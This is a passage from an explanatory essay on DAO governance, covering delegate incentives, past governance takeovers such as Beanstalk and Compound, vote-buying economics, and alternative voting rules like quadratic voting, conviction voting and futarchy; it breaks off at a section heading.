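But choosing a good delegate also takes work, and monitoring one takes more. A small holder with no reason to read one proposal has little reason to read a delegate's whole voting record. Messias and Ide point out that Tally let holders sort delegates by voting power or number of supporters, or list them randomly, but gave little help in finding someone with similar views. This could help prominent delegates attract more votes because they already had many. At ENS, one delegate had more than 6,600 supporters.

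Messias and Ide also conclude that delegates' priorities often differ from those of the people they represent, but their evidence for this is weaker. They used a language model to identify the interests of 391 forum participants and sorted the participants into five groups, such as people concerned with finance or with new technology. This shows that members care about different things, but not how often delegates vote against their supporters' wishes.

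Some delegates never vote. *The On-Chain and Off-Chain Mechanisms of DAO-to-DAO Voting* (2026) identified 38 cases in which one DAO held delegated votes in another, and only 16 of those delegates had ever voted. Holders can take their votes back from a delegate, but only if they notice that it is inactive. Some developers hope that AI delegates will reduce the effort of paying attention.

### Does paying voters help?

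If informed voting benefits everyone, a DAO could pay for it from its treasury. *Rewarding Informed Voting in PoS Governance* (Beccuti and Schneider, 2026) analyses how to do this for the delegates of Cardano, another blockchain.

In the model, a proposal is either good or bad, and an odd number of delegates must decide whether to accept it. Each delegate chooses an effort *x* between 0 and ½, and each unit of effort lowers the delegate's utility by *a*. A delegate who makes no effort has a 50% chance of judging the proposal correctly, and effort raises that chance to ½ + *x*. More effort also attracts more delegated votes. The delegates care only about their pay and their effort, not about whether the proposal passes.

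The simplest rule for paying delegates divides a fixed budget among them in proportion to their voting power. This gives delegates a reason to do research, because it wins them votes and so a larger share. But they earn the same amount however they vote, so they have no financial reason to act on what they learn.

Beccuti and Schneider's alternative pays only delegates on the winning side, and only if that side includes a majority of the delegates by head count. If the other delegates vote according to their own research, the answer a delegate believes is right is also the one most likely to win, so voting honestly earns the most. The head-count requirement prevents one very powerful delegate from winning alone and taking the whole budget.

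With three delegates, a budget of 1.2, a cost of 1 per unit of effort and even odds at the start, the two rules compare as follows:

| | Pay by voting power | Pay the winning side |
|---|---|---|
| Effort per delegate | 0.267 | 0.317 |
| Chance that one delegate is right | 76.7% | 81.7% |
| Chance that the majority is right | 86.2% | 91.2% |
| Pay minus cost of effort | 0.133 | 0.083 |

The last row is a problem for the new rule, because the budget is the same and the delegates do more work for no more pay. The rule also allows an outcome in which they make less effort, which all of them would prefer. Worse, it allows an outcome in which everyone accepts every proposal, whatever their research suggests, and the DAO would still look active and united from outside. Each delegate is then on the winning side, and anyone who votes honestly against a proposal loses their pay.

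These problems arise because the contract has data on how delegates voted but not on whether the proposal was good. Beccuti and Schneider prove that when one answer is more likely from the start, no payment rule can make honest voting the strictly better choice in every case. If the other delegates have done so little research that they all vote for the more likely answer, a delegate with strong evidence against it can earn no more by disagreeing than by agreeing.

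A fixed budget also pays for less effort from each delegate as the group grows. Under the simplest rule, dividing the same 1.2 equally among 101 delegates would reduce each one's effort to about 0.012 and the majority's accuracy to about 59%. Beccuti and Schneider show that, as the number of equal delegates grows, the advantage of voting over simply choosing the initial favourite disappears under any payment rule. A DAO could avoid this by paying a few people to study proposals properly, but those people would then have most of the influence.

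Schemes for paying delegates mostly reward things that are easy to check. One for Arbitrum, described on Goverland, requires delegates to vote on at least 75% of proposals in a month and to publish their reasons within five days of a vote. The published reasons give token holders something to judge delegates by, but the scheme also requires a minimum amount of voting power, which favours established delegates. Another proposal on Goverland would pay no delegates in any month when a vote missed its quorum. This would give delegates a shared interest in voting, but it wouldn't reward them for judging proposals correctly.

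### Should large holders decide because they have the most at stake?

One could also defend the dominance of large holders. They lose the most money if the token's price falls, and the earlier example shows that they have the strongest reason to study proposals. Company shareholders usually vote in proportion to their shares for much the same reasons. This is a good argument for decisions that affect every token equally, such as whether to fix a bug.

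It assumes, however, that voters own the tokens they vote with. Convex votes at Curve with tokens whose profits go mostly to other people. Messias and Ide cite research on Uniswap which found that delegates with few tokens of their own, and those connected to major venture capital firms, attracted a disproportionate share of delegations. Such delegates may be excellent, but their personal stake doesn't guarantee it.

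Tokens also measure only one kind of stake. Someone who borrows through a DAO's lending program may lose a home deposit if the DAO changes the rules badly, but can't vote without the DAO's tokens. A member with $1,000 in tokens may have most of their savings at stake, while a fund can lose $1 million without much trouble.

The argument is weakest when a proposal benefits some holders more than others. Suppose someone with 20% of the tokens proposes that the treasury pay $1 million to a company they own. The company gains $1 million, while the holder's share of the treasury falls by $200,000 and the other members lose $800,000. The holder's large stake does not deter this proposal, and may be enough to pass it when turnout is low.

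## How have DAOs been taken over by people who followed the rules?

Someone who wins a vote can empty a DAO's treasury without exploiting a bug. *SoK* (Feichtinger, Fritsch and colleagues, 2024) surveyed 28 attacks and other incidents and found that 14 involved someone with a large holding of tokens, while 9 exploited flaws in code. Four takeovers show how a vote can meet every condition in a DAO's contracts without expressing what its members want. At Build Finance, almost nobody knew that a vote was happening. At Beanstalk, the winner had borrowed the votes for a single transaction. Members of Tornado Cash approved a program that its author then replaced, and at Compound a bloc of large holders outvoted everyone else.

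### Build Finance: 5,000 votes to none

Build Finance funded new crypto projects with its own token, BUILD. Its members could vote on who controlled the contract that created new tokens. A vote lasted 24 hours, and a proposal needed few votes to pass. By early 2022 the project had gone quiet, and members were asking the team for news.

On 9 February, a token holder called suho.eth proposed to take control of the token contract. A bot announced the proposal in the group's chat, a moderator asked members to oppose it, and it failed. According to the blog post *Who Controls a DAO?*, suho.eth had only about 2,000 tokens, and one opposing voter was enough to defeat the proposal. The holder then moved tokens to another wallet and tried again. This time the bot posted no announcement, and the proposal passed by 5,000 votes to none, with less than 4% of the 130,000 tokens the DAO had issued.

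The winner created 1.1 million BUILD, sold them for the other currencies in two trading pools, took another 130,000 tokens from the treasury and then created a billion more BUILD. The Block's *Build Finance DAO suffers 'hostile governance takeover,' loses $470,000* (2022) based its estimate on the ether the winner sent to a mixing service to hide its origin. Beosin (2022), a blockchain security firm, also counted other currencies and put the loss at $1.12 million. The team contacted the winner, who showed no interest in returning anything, and the DAO stopped operating.

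### Beanstalk: votes borrowed for one transaction

Beanstalk issued a token meant to stay worth one dollar and gave voting weight to people who deposited money. An ordinary proposal had to go through a full voting period, but an emergency function would execute any proposal that was at least 24 hours old and had two-thirds of the voting weight behind it. The contract calculated that share from the deposits it held when someone called the function.

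This left Beanstalk open to a flash loan, which a borrower takes out and repays within one blockchain transaction. If the borrower cannot repay, the whole transaction fails, so the lender needs no collateral. Stephens, in *Flash loan governance vulnerability*, describes the attack of April 2022 in these steps:

1. On 16 April, the attacker deposited enough to submit two proposals. One would donate $250,000 to Ukraine, and the other would carry out the theft.
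2. A day later, the attacker borrowed more than $1 billion, converted it into tokens that Beanstalk accepted and deposited them, which gave the attacker about 79% of the voting weight.
3. The attacker called the emergency function, and the second proposal sent all the deposits to the attacker.
4. The attacker repaid the loan before the transaction ended.

The loss was about $182 million, counting Beanstalk's own tokens, whose price immediately fell by 90%. Beanstalk Farms' *Beanstalk Governance Exploit* (2022) put the theft of users' other assets at about $77 million. The Paypers reported that the project's leaders admitted they had not used a "flash loan resistant measure" of support. An outside firm that had audited Beanstalk said the developers added the vulnerable code after the audit, but the developers disputed this.

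The team paused the program, removed on-chain voting and held a public fundraiser to replace the $77 million. Beanstalk reopened in August 2022. Its members now vote on Snapshot, and five of nine people must sign any change to the contracts.

### Tornado Cash: code that changed after the vote

Tornado Cash mixes users' coins to hide where they came from. Each proposal to its DAO gave the address of a contract, and if members approved the proposal, the DAO ran the code at that address.

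In May 2023, an attacker bought some of the Tornado Cash DAO's TORN tokens and submitted a proposal that closely resembled one members had already accepted, but with an added function that could delete the proposal's contract. After members approved it, the attacker used the function to delete the contract and put different code at the same address. The new code gave the attacker 1.2 million votes, against about 700,000 legitimate ones.

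Members had locked their TORN in the voting system, and the attacker could now withdraw and sell it. Fortune (2023) reported a loss of more than $1 million, while OpenZeppelin (2023) estimated that the attacker sold about $750,000 of TORN. The attacker then proposed to give control back. Blockworks' *Hijacker's Remorse in Tornado Cash Governance Tussle?* reported that members were sceptical, but they no longer had enough votes to insist on better terms. The proposal passed on 26 May, six days after the takeover.

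### Compound: a majority in the last 34 minutes

Compound's published rules allow anyone with 25,000 votes to make a proposal, which then goes through a review period, a vote and a timelock. In 2024, a group called the Golden Boys, led by a trader known as Humpy, asked the DAO to invest some of its COMP tokens in a vault the group had built. The vault would place the tokens in a trading pool to earn a return.

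The Golden Boys first requested, on Tally, that 92,000 COMP go to a wallet they controlled. When members objected to this, they offered a "Trust Setup", a contract that would limit the group to actions Compound's voters had approved. The second request missed the quorum. The third, Proposal 289, was for 499,000 COMP, worth about $24 million, for one year. The Block's *$24 million Compound Finance proposal passed by whale over DAO objections* put this at 5% of the treasury, while Bankless' *Compound Reels as Whale Voter Dominates DAO* put it at a quarter. The larger figure is probably right, because the group's earlier proposals described 92,000 COMP as 5% of the treasury's holdings, which would make 499,000 about 27%.

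Compound's Proposal 289 passed on 28 July 2024 by 682,191 votes to 633,636. *On Exercising Governance Power in Decentralized Autonomous Organizations* (Pahari, Chandrasekaran et al., 2026) linked 29 wallets to the bloc behind the proposal. Over four months these wallets had received 563,790 COMP tokens through exchanges, and they had borrowed another 118,089 from Compound. If the bloc voted with all of these tokens, everyone else cast only about 300 of the votes in favour.

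Forum members had suspected that the bloc held about 325,000 COMP, less than half the true number. About 82% of the votes in favour came in the last 34 minutes, a tactic called vote sniping. Opposition had shrunk with each of the three proposals, and Pahari and colleagues suggest that members expected the last one to fail like the others.

The two sides reached a deal before the DAO had paid out the grant. According to CoinDesk's *COMP Token Rises as Whale Backs Down on Supposed 'Governance Attack'* (2024), Humpy would withdraw Proposal 289, and Compound would create a product, controlled by the DAO, that paid 30% of Compound's market reserves each year to holders who staked their COMP. Compound's members later voted to allow proposals to be vetoed.

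### What does it cost to outvote a DAO?

Suppose that 15% of a DAO's tokens vote and that all of them oppose an attacker. If the attacker buys tokens from people who don't vote, the opposition stays at 15%, so the attacker needs more than 15% of the supply to win. Buying a token from an opponent adds a vote for the attacker and removes one against. An attacker who buys only from opponents therefore needs just over 7.5%, which leaves the opponents with just under 7.5%.

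More generally, suppose opponents start with a share *v* of the supply, and the attacker buys *a* from non-voters and *b* from opponents. The attacker wins if *a* + *b* is greater than *v* − *b*, or in other words if *a* + 2*b* is greater than *v*. For a DAO with 100 million tokens priced at $2, the minimum purchases are:

| Share that votes, all against | Sellers | Attacker needs more than | Price |
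|---|---|---|---|
| 15% | Non-voters | 15 million tokens | $30 million |
| 15% | Opponents | 7.5 million tokens | $15 million |
| 5% | Non-voters | 5 million tokens | $10 million |
| 5% | Opponents | 2.5 million tokens | $5 million |

The lower turnout is more realistic for most DAOs. A quorum can raise the minimum number of tokens an attacker needs. If a proposal needs votes in favour from 4% of the supply, the attacker in the last row has to buy 4 million tokens. An attacker usually can't choose who sells. Opponents who know about the attack may refuse to sell, and a large purchase pushes up the price.

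These sums are what an attacker must spend upfront. The attack may cost much less in the end, because the attacker can sell the tokens afterwards. In November 2023, someone bought tokens in Indexed Finance, made a proposal to seize its assets, voted for it and sold the tokens, all within about ten hours. The final cost is the value the tokens lose while the attacker holds them, plus trading fees. If someone buys $10 million of tokens, takes $8 million in other currencies from the treasury and sells the tokens for half what they paid, they make $3 million before fees.

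A takeover is most tempting when a DAO's treasury is worth more than the votes that control it. Feichtinger and colleagues found that in March 2024 the DAO of Ampleforth, another token project, held assets, not counting its own tokens, worth about five times all its delegated tokens. This was unusual. Many of the treasuries they examined held little except the DAO's own token, which would lose value in an attack.

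Borrowing tokens is cheaper than buying them because the borrower pays interest but does not bear the fall in price. At 10% a year, borrowing $10 million of tokens for ten days costs about $27,000. The borrower must usually put up collateral but gets it back. A flash loan requires no collateral, but it works only if the DAO counts the votes within the same transaction.

The main limit on takeovers that use borrowed tokens is how many are available to borrow. The bloc behind Compound's Proposal 289 could borrow only 118,089 tokens, about a sixth of its votes, but they changed the result. Without them, and with everything else the same, the proposal would have lost by about 69,500 votes.

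A DAO also can't easily tell how many tokens an attacker could buy. Feichtinger and colleagues estimated in March 2024 that the COMP available on Uniswap amounted to about 15% of the votes in a typical Compound decision. They warned that they could not measure the supply on conventional exchanges, where the bloc got most of its tokens.

### Buying votes without buying tokens

The case for letting large holders decide is based on their financial stake, but people can acquire votes without that stake. Feichtinger and colleagues cite Vitalik Buterin's argument that under coin voting, another name for token-weighted voting, small holders may rationally sell their votes for very little.

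Suppose an attack would halve the value of a DAO's tokens, so that a member with $1,000 of tokens would lose $500. If that member's vote has a 1 in 10,000 chance of deciding the result, selling it costs them an average of 5 cents, so they gain by accepting $1. An attacker could buy the votes of 10,000 such members for $10,000, and together those members would lose $5 million.

Delegates may be even cheaper to bribe, since they can vote with millions of tokens they don't own and lose nothing if the price falls. But most of them are publicly known, and if they took a bribe they could lose their reputation or future income, or face a criminal charge. *Voting-Bloc Entropy* points out that a briber can deal with a few large voters in a concentrated DAO but must reach many people in a dispersed one. A smart contract makes it easier to buy votes from many people because it can pay each seller automatically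 after checking how they voted, as Votium, an active marketplace, already does.

Paladin Lending rents out votes. Holders deposit tokens in a pool, and customers pay a fee to become the delegate for some of those tokens. Customers need no collateral because they never receive the tokens. Feichtinger and colleagues found that the pools were too small for anyone to take over a DAO with them alone. Researchers have also built prototypes of "Dark DAOs", which would buy votes secretly so that other members could not see an attack coming. As of 2024, nobody knew of one in use.

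A voter can even profit from harming the DAO. Balietti and colleagues describe a trader who bets that a token's price will fall and then votes for a decision that makes it fall. Token-weighted voting is based on the assumption that people with more tokens have more reason to protect the DAO, but more tokens would give this trader more power to damage it.

### When is a majority an attack?

All four proposals met the conditions in the code, so meeting them does not distinguish an attack from an ordinary decision. Feichtinger and colleagues make the distinction by looking at who gets the money. DigixDAO's members voted to close it and return the ether in its treasury to all token holders, which was not an attack because each holder received a proportionate share. If a majority divides the treasury only among its own members, it is taking money from the other holders.

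*Who Controls a DAO?* applies a similar test to Build Finance. One could say that the token holders elected suho.eth as their new manager by 5,000 votes to none, and that suho.eth then closed the business and kept the cash. In a company, keeping the cash would be the only clear breach of the manager's duty to shareholders. If suho.eth had written new voting rules and run the DAO honestly, this would have been an ordinary hostile takeover. When the old team announced its loss on Twitter, the most popular reply was that the team should hand over its Twitter account to the DAO's new controller.

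By this test, what happened at Build Finance, Beanstalk and Tornado Cash was wrong, but the test does not settle the dispute at Compound. Humpy called Proposal 289 a genuine attempt to earn a return for COMP holders. In CoinDesk's *COMP Down 6.7% after Supposed 'Governance Attack' on Compound DAO* (2024), Humpy said that the Trust Setup "doesn't permit stealing/diverting of funds". The investment was for one year, and the proposal stated where the money would go. The group had also changed its plan after members criticised it. The bloc had borrowed only a sixth of its votes, so it stood to lose a good deal if the vault failed and COMP fell.

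Opponents replied that the Golden Boys would have too much control over the money. They also had reason to distrust Humpy. *The Vulnerable Nature of Decentralized Governance in DeFi* (2023) describes an earlier contest at the exchange program Balancer, where members voted to stop the rewards to a pool that Humpy had used to collect large amounts of new tokens. But that history does not show that Proposal 289 was a theft. Neither does the bloc's secrecy, since a group that sincerely believed in its vault might also hide its strength to win.

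Another test is whether the result would have been the same if every member had known what was happening and had time to respond. The Build Finance takeover would have failed, because one alert voter had defeated the first attempt. Beanstalk's depositors would not have given away their deposits, and Tornado Cash's members never approved the code that ran. Whether Compound's Proposal 289 would still have passed is uncertain. Its opponents lost by only 48,555 votes and did not know how many they needed, so they might have found more, but the bloc supporting it might also have bought more. Either way, the vote was a poor measure of what members wanted, since nearly all the support came from one group.

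No contract can apply this test, because it concerns a vote that never took place. Beanstalk now leaves the judgment to nine human signers. Under Beanstalk DAO's *Disclosures*, they carry out the members' votes unless a flash loan or other governance attack has distorted the result. The members approved this arrangement, but one signer chose the other eight, who are anonymous.

### Which safeguards would have worked?

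| | Earlier balance snapshot | Timelock | Veto | Check of code against description |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Build Finance | Probably not | Only if someone noticed | Yes, if its holder noticed | No |
| Beanstalk | Yes | Probably, if someone could cancel | Only before the loan, unless there was also a timelock | Probably |
| Tornado Cash | No | Only if someone checked the code again | Yes, if its holder saw the code change | Yes, if it caught the deletion function |
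| Compound | No | It gave time for a deal | Yes | No |

Counting votes from a snapshot of balances taken before the vote stops attackers from voting with flash-loaned tokens, because they didn't hold the tokens when the snapshot was taken. It does little against people who buy early, as Compound's bloc did. A snapshot can also help defenders, as it did when a second attacker targeted Indexed Finance. Members were already voting on a proposal to lock up its assets permanently. The attacker had bought tokens too late to vote on that proposal and settled for about $10,000.

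Beanstalk had a 24-hour delay, but it came before the decisive votes were cast. A delay after the vote would have given the team time to see that someone had suddenly acquired 79% of the voting weight. At Tornado Cash, such a delay could have helped the attacker, who needed time to replace the code.

Pahari and colleagues examined ten attacks in which someone had acquired tokens. They report that in each of the five that failed, a trusted party could veto the proposal or refuse to carry it out. Feichtinger and colleagues, however, credit ordinary opposing votes with stopping the first attempt at Indexed Finance. A veto also doesn't help if nobody is watching for attacks, and Yuan Finance lost its money despite having one. Whoever holds a veto can also use it to overrule a genuine majority.

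Checking code would have helped most at Tornado Cash, but comparing the visible code with its description was not enough, because the two matched except for a function that allowed the code to be deleted. A safer contract would record a digital fingerprint of the code that members approved and run only code that matches it. At Beanstalk, Stephens notes, the attacker submitted a malicious proposal that pointed to an address holding no code at the time. Voters could not have read what they were approving, and a rule against proposals that point to empty addresses would have blocked that version of the attack.

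Other rules deal with late votes. On the last day of a vote at Lido, which also runs financial software, members can only vote against a proposal. Three other DAOs extend voting by two days if a proposal reaches its quorum late. Pahari and colleagues think that either rule would probably have defeated Proposal 289. Of the 48 DAOs they studied, seven, including Uniswap and Gitcoin, had all three weaknesses they identified at Compound: anyone could buy votes and use them at once, nothing prevented vote sniping, and no outside party could stop a proposal.

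*Who Controls a DAO?* recommends counting every abstention as a vote for leaving things as they are, so that a change of control would need a majority of all tokens. This rule would have stopped the takeover of Build Finance and the grant at Compound. But in a DAO where only 5% of tokens usually vote, it would also stop nearly every other proposal.

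## Do other voting rules capture a group's preferences better?

Nearly every vote described so far counted tokens. DAOs have also tried rules that measure how strongly members feel, how long they keep supporting something, or how many of them agree, and they have left some decisions to betting markets. Two theorems show that no rule for combining preferences can have every desirable property.

### What no voting rule can do

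Suppose three members with equal votes must choose between burning some tokens, funding a grant and saving the money.

| Member | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | Burn | Grant | Save |
| Ben | Grant | Save | Burn |
| Cleo | Save | Burn | Grant |

One majority prefers burning to the grant, another prefers the grant to saving, and another prefers saving to burning. The group's preferences form a cycle, so whoever decides the order of the votes decides the result. If the first vote is between burning and the grant, burning wins and then loses to saving. If the first vote is between the grant and saving, the grant wins and then loses to burning.

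The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Arrow’s Theorem* (2014) credits the Marquis de Condorcet with discovering this paradox in 1785. The economist Kenneth Arrow showed that the trouble goes well beyond majority voting. His theorem is about rules that turn people's rankings of three or more options into one ranking for the group. No such rule can meet all of these conditions:

- It works for every possible combination of individual rankings.
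- It always produces a ranking, never a circle.
- If everyone prefers one option to another, so does the group.
- No one person's preferences always prevail.
- The group's ranking of any two options depends only on how members rank those two.

The Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem is about honest voting. Suppose 40 members want the burn most, 35 want the grant, and 25 want to save, with the grant as their second choice. If everyone votes for their favourite, the burn wins. The 25 savers do better by voting for the grant, which then wins by 60 to 40. Allan Gibbard and Mark Satterthwaite proved separately in the 1970s that if a rule picks one winner from rankings without using chance, and at least three options can win, then either one person always decides the winner or some voter can sometimes gain by misreporting their preferences.

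Most DAO ballots are yes-or-no votes, to which neither theorem applies. But someone first has to reduce the alternatives to two, as Uniswap Labs and the Uniswap Foundation did when they put a token burn and a budget into one package. Arrow's theorem also doesn't cover rules that use information beyond rankings, such as how strongly people feel. Ballots that collect this information may record more about what members want, but Gibbard proved a broader theorem that covers these rules too, so they can't guarantee that members will vote honestly.

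### Quadratic voting and the Sybil attack

Under quadratic voting, casting *v* votes on a proposal costs *v*² credits. One vote costs 1 credit, two cost 4 and ten cost 100. Each vote costs more than the one before, so members stop buying when the next vote is no longer worth its price. Someone who cares twice as much should buy about twice as many votes.

Suppose seven members each have 100 credits to spend over a year. Two of them badly want a proposal to pass, and each spends 64 credits on 8 votes. The other five mildly oppose it, and each spends 4 credits on 2 votes. The proposal passes 16 to 10, although it would have lost 5 to 2 with one vote per person.

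A DAO can also let members pay for votes with tokens. Someone with 10,000 tokens can then cast 100 votes, only ten times as many as someone with 100 tokens. This would greatly weaken whales if they kept their tokens in one wallet. But an owner who splits 100 tokens evenly over 100 wallets can cast 100 votes instead of 10. In general, *T* tokens spread evenly over *k* wallets buy √(*kT*) votes.

This is a Sybil attack, which means gaining influence by posing as many people. Token-weighted voting is immune to it, because splitting a holding among wallets doesn't change its total voting power. A quadratic rule needs proof of personhood, which is evidence that each voter is a different human being. Blockchains don't provide this evidence, since anyone can open as many wallets as they like.

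Optimism, another network that handles transactions more cheaply than Ethereum, avoided the problem by choosing its voters. Its DAO has run several rounds of "retroactive" funding, which rewards projects for useful work they have already done. In the first round, 24 selected voters divided the money by a quadratic rule. Each project's share was the sum of the square roots of the tokens each voter assigned to it, divided by the total of these sums for all projects (Briman, Talmon and colleagues, 2025, *A Social Choice Analysis of Optimism's Retroactive Project Funding*).

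Proof of personhood can't detect or prevent deals between real people. *Evaluating Voting Design Vulnerabilities for Retroactive Funding* (Yu, Gao and colleagues, 2025) describes two voters with 100 tokens each who care about different projects. If each supports only their own project, each project gets √100, or 10 votes. If each gives 50 tokens to both projects, each project gets √50 + √50, or about 14.1 votes. Ten voters who made the same deal over ten projects would multiply their votes by √10, or about 3.2, the same gain as if each had split their tokens over ten wallets.

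Voters in the first round also could not tell how much more valuable one project was than another, according to *Three Fundamental Problems in Ethereum Public Goods Funding*. Optimism used the average of the votes in its second round and versions of the median in the next two.

Taking the median reduces the effect of extreme votes, but the third round left out votes of zero when calculating it, and Yu and colleagues show how opponents could exploit that. Suppose five voters assign a project 10, 20, 30, 40 and 50 tokens, for a median of 30. If two opponents each assign it a tiny fraction of a token instead of zero, the median falls to 20. If four opponents do this, it falls to 10.

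Briman and colleagues checked eight rules, including the four Optimism had used, against seven desirable properties. The quadratic rule had two, the average had five and the third round's median had none. No rule had all seven. The one they recommend adds artificial votes to each project's median and adjusts them until the totals fit the budget. Under this rule, a minority devoted to one project may get less than its proportionate share, but voters have no reason to lie if they judge a budget only by its total distance from their own ideal budget, as Briman and colleagues assume. Because of that assumption, the result doesn't contradict Gibbard. Voters with other kinds of preferences might still gain by lying.

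### Quadratic funding at Gitcoin

Gitcoin applies the same mathematics to donations. People give to open-source projects they like, and a shared pool adds a match. The formula adds up the square roots of the donations to a project and squares the result to get the project's total funding. The match is the difference between that total and the donations.

| Donations | Total under the formula | Match |
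|---|---|---|
| 1 person gives $100 | (√100)² = $100 | $0 |
| 4 people give $25 each | (4 × √25)² = $400 | $300 |
| 100 people give $1 each | (100 × √1)² = $10,000 | $9,900 |

These matches come to $10,200. If the pool held only $5,100, each project would get half its match.

The argument for the formula is that people give too little to free software because each donor pays the whole cost of a donation but shares the benefit with everyone who uses the software. Many small donations suggest that many people benefit from a project, so the formula adds the most to projects that receive them.

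But a person with 100 wallets looks exactly like the last row of the table. If the project is their own, they get their $100 back as well as the match. Because a Sybil attack here wins money rather than just influence over a vote, Gitcoin needed a defence early on. It developed Passport, which scores wallets on evidence such as their owner's online accounts and past transactions. A required score high enough to stop cheats who patiently build up this evidence also excludes honest newcomers with little history.

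Passport also can't detect whether 100 real donors acted independently. Donations to a popular project may look the same as donations from a well-organized group of friends. Gitcoin could reduce the match for people who often donate to the same projects, but people with similar needs would do so even without coordinating.

### Conviction voting

Conviction voting has no closing date. Members place tokens behind the proposals they support, and that support builds for as long as the tokens stay there. A proposal passes when its accumulated support, or conviction, reaches a threshold. Balietti and colleagues list conviction voting among the modules that a DAO can add to its existing rules.

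Each day, the program keeps a fraction *a* of the previous day's conviction and adds the tokens *x* now in support:

today's conviction = *a* × yesterday's conviction + *x*

If support stays constant, conviction rises quickly at first and then levels off at *x* ÷ (1 − *a*). With *a* at 0.9 and a threshold of 6,000, it grows as follows:

| Tokens in support | After 7 days | After 30 days | Upper limit | Passes |
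|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 2,609 | 4,788 | 5,000 | Never |
| 1,000 | 5,217 | 9,576 | 10,000 | Day 9 |
| 2,000 | 10,434 | 19,152 | 20,000 | Day 4 |

If the supporters leave, the conviction falls by a tenth each day, so about half is gone in a week.

The online community 1Hive began using this rule in 2020 to make grants from a common pool. Requests for a larger share of the pool had to meet a higher threshold. Small groups can get small grants without persuading everyone else to vote, which suits an organization where most members are inactive. The delay also makes sudden attacks harder. For example, the last-minute votes that passed the disputed grant at Compound would have had hardly any time to build up.

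Large holders still have more power under this rule. Someone with 6,000 tokens could pass the proposal in the table on the first day. In its simplest form the rule also has no vote against, so opponents can only support another proposal and hope it uses up the money first. Leaving tokens in place may show lasting commitment or forgetfulness, so a proposal can pass on the support of people who changed their minds weeks ago and never moved their tokens. The rule is also too slow for an urgent repair, unless large holders support the repair.

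### A second chamber at Optimism

A DAO can keep its token vote and add a second chamber in which each member has one vote. If a proposal needs a majority in both, neither large token holders nor a majority of members with few tokens can pass it alone. In the example vote at the start, the payment had more tokens behind it but far more people against it, so a second chamber made up of the same people would have stopped it.

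Optimism set up the best-known chamber of this kind, the Citizens' House, alongside its Token House. *Citizens' House History and Evolution* says the new house was meant to reduce the concentration of power, guard against capture of the Token House and distribute retroactive funding. The Optimism Foundation chose the first 24 citizens. They then invited others, and the house grew to 71 members and later to 146.

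This left open whom the citizens represented. Optimism compared them with a random sample of its community and found no significant differences in how the two groups voted on funding. But both groups consisted mostly of enthusiasts who enjoyed governance and had time for it. The developers of major applications were usually too busy to take part, so giving everyone an equal vote didn't get their preferences counted.

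In mid-2025 Optimism redefined citizenship. Under the rules described in *Governance in Season 8* (Cuesta Cañada, 2025), the house would have three groups: up to 1,000 users of the network, at least 100 applications and at least 15 blockchains built with Optimism's software. Users had to show sustained activity and prove their personhood with Passport or with World ID, which scans people's eyes. Each organization had one vote, which changed the rule from one vote per person to one vote per member.

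To save members time, many decisions now passed automatically unless enough members objected. The Optimism Foundation's *Governor Upgrade Proposal* (2025) passed this way in November. None of the blockchains or applications signalled a veto, and only 0.9% of users and 0.7% of token delegates did. These figures don't measure turnout, because members who were content had no reason to vote. They also don't show whether members who stayed silent were content or had never looked at the proposal.

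In June 2026, Optimism's *Governance Update #12* announced an indefinite pause of the Citizens' House, giving "low and decreasing" participation as one reason. Optimism suggested that its large customers now needed a vote less because they could choose which upgrades to adopt or run the software themselves. A member replied that the pause removed an important check on wealthy token holders.

Citizens may also have stayed away because their votes decided so little. In *Petition*, an appeal for faster decentralization, getty.gfxlabs.eth complained that neither house could execute code and that both relied on the Foundation even to create proposals. The Foundation had also chosen the first citizens, redefined who qualified and then paused the house. A house that gives its members equal votes still needs someone to decide who belongs, and whoever decides can have more power than any member.

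### Futarchy: voting on goals, betting on policies

Futarchy, proposed by the economist Robin Hanson, separates deciding what a group wants from deciding how to get it. Members choose a measure of success, and a market predicts which policy would do best by that measure. The leading example is MetaDAO, on the Solana blockchain, which uses the price of a DAO's own token as the measure.

A decision takes four steps:

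1. Traders deposit dollars or tokens and receive two versions of each, one that counts only if the proposal passes and one that counts only if it fails.
2. They trade the "pass" versions in one market and the "fail" versions in another, which produces two prices for the token.
3. The proposal passes if the average pass price is higher than the average fail price by a set margin.
4. The program honours the trades in the market that matches the outcome and cancels the others.

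With a margin *h*, a proposal passes only if the pass price exceeds (1 + *h*) times the fail price. Blockworks' *Understanding futarchy on Solana* gives the example of a proposal to cut a DAO's wasteful rewards by 70%, with a margin of 3%. If the token trades at $1.00 in the fail market, it must trade above $1.03 in the pass market for the cut to go ahead. Holders who receive the rewards might vote against the cut, but traders can profit from predicting its effect correctly even if they have no other interest in the DAO.

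*Conditional Markets Are Beginning to Blossom*, a report by the crypto investment firm Galaxy, found in October 2026 that conditional markets governed $50.5 million across 22 DAOs. MetaDAO earned $2.51 million in fees in the last quarter of 2025, according to Pine Analytics' *MetaDAO Q4 2025 Quarterly Report*. This shows that people will pay to trade in these markets. It is harder to establish whether the markets lead to good decisions, because nobody can observe what the price would have been under the rejected option.

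GnosisDAO has approved a more cautious version, a nine-month pilot that kas.eth proposed in *GIP-145*. The pilot displays a market's estimate of how each proposal would affect the token's price, and members then vote as usual.

### Optimism's test against a committee

In 2025, Optimism ran a rare direct comparison between a market and the DAO's Grants Council. Each chose five projects from the same list of 22, and every chosen project was to receive 100,000 of Optimism's OP tokens. The aim was to increase the value of the assets people had deposited with the projects, called "total value locked", on Optimism's network and others built with its software. Optimism gave the market's forecasters play money and promised real rewards to the best of them.

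Optimism's *Futarchy v1 Preliminary Findings* reports that 430 forecasters took part after the organizers removed 4,122 suspected bots, about nine in ten sign-ups. The market and the council agreed on two projects. Over 84 days, deposits at the market's five projects grew by about $32.5 million more than deposits at the council's top five.

Most of that difference came from one project, Balancer & Beets, which the council had ranked sixth, one point short of its top five. The market picked the two best performers but also the worst. Its five choices grew by about $31 million, far less than the forecast of about $239 million. The highest forecast was $59 million for Rocket Pool, whose deposits stayed at zero.

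A council member called the comparison unfair because the council had received a list of names with no details of how the projects would use the grants. Optimism replied that the council had been free to run its usual application process. Either way, three differing choices on each side are too few to show which method is better.

The grants themselves may not have caused the growth. A follow-up in Optimism's *S7 Grants Council Impact Analysis* compared projects just above and below the market's cut-off, where the forecasts were almost identical. The grants seemed to increase deposits, but the effect was not statistically significant after adjusting for each project's earlier growth. The market may have been good at identifying projects that would have grown anyway, but a grant programme needs to find projects that will grow because of the grant.

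### How someone could cheat the market

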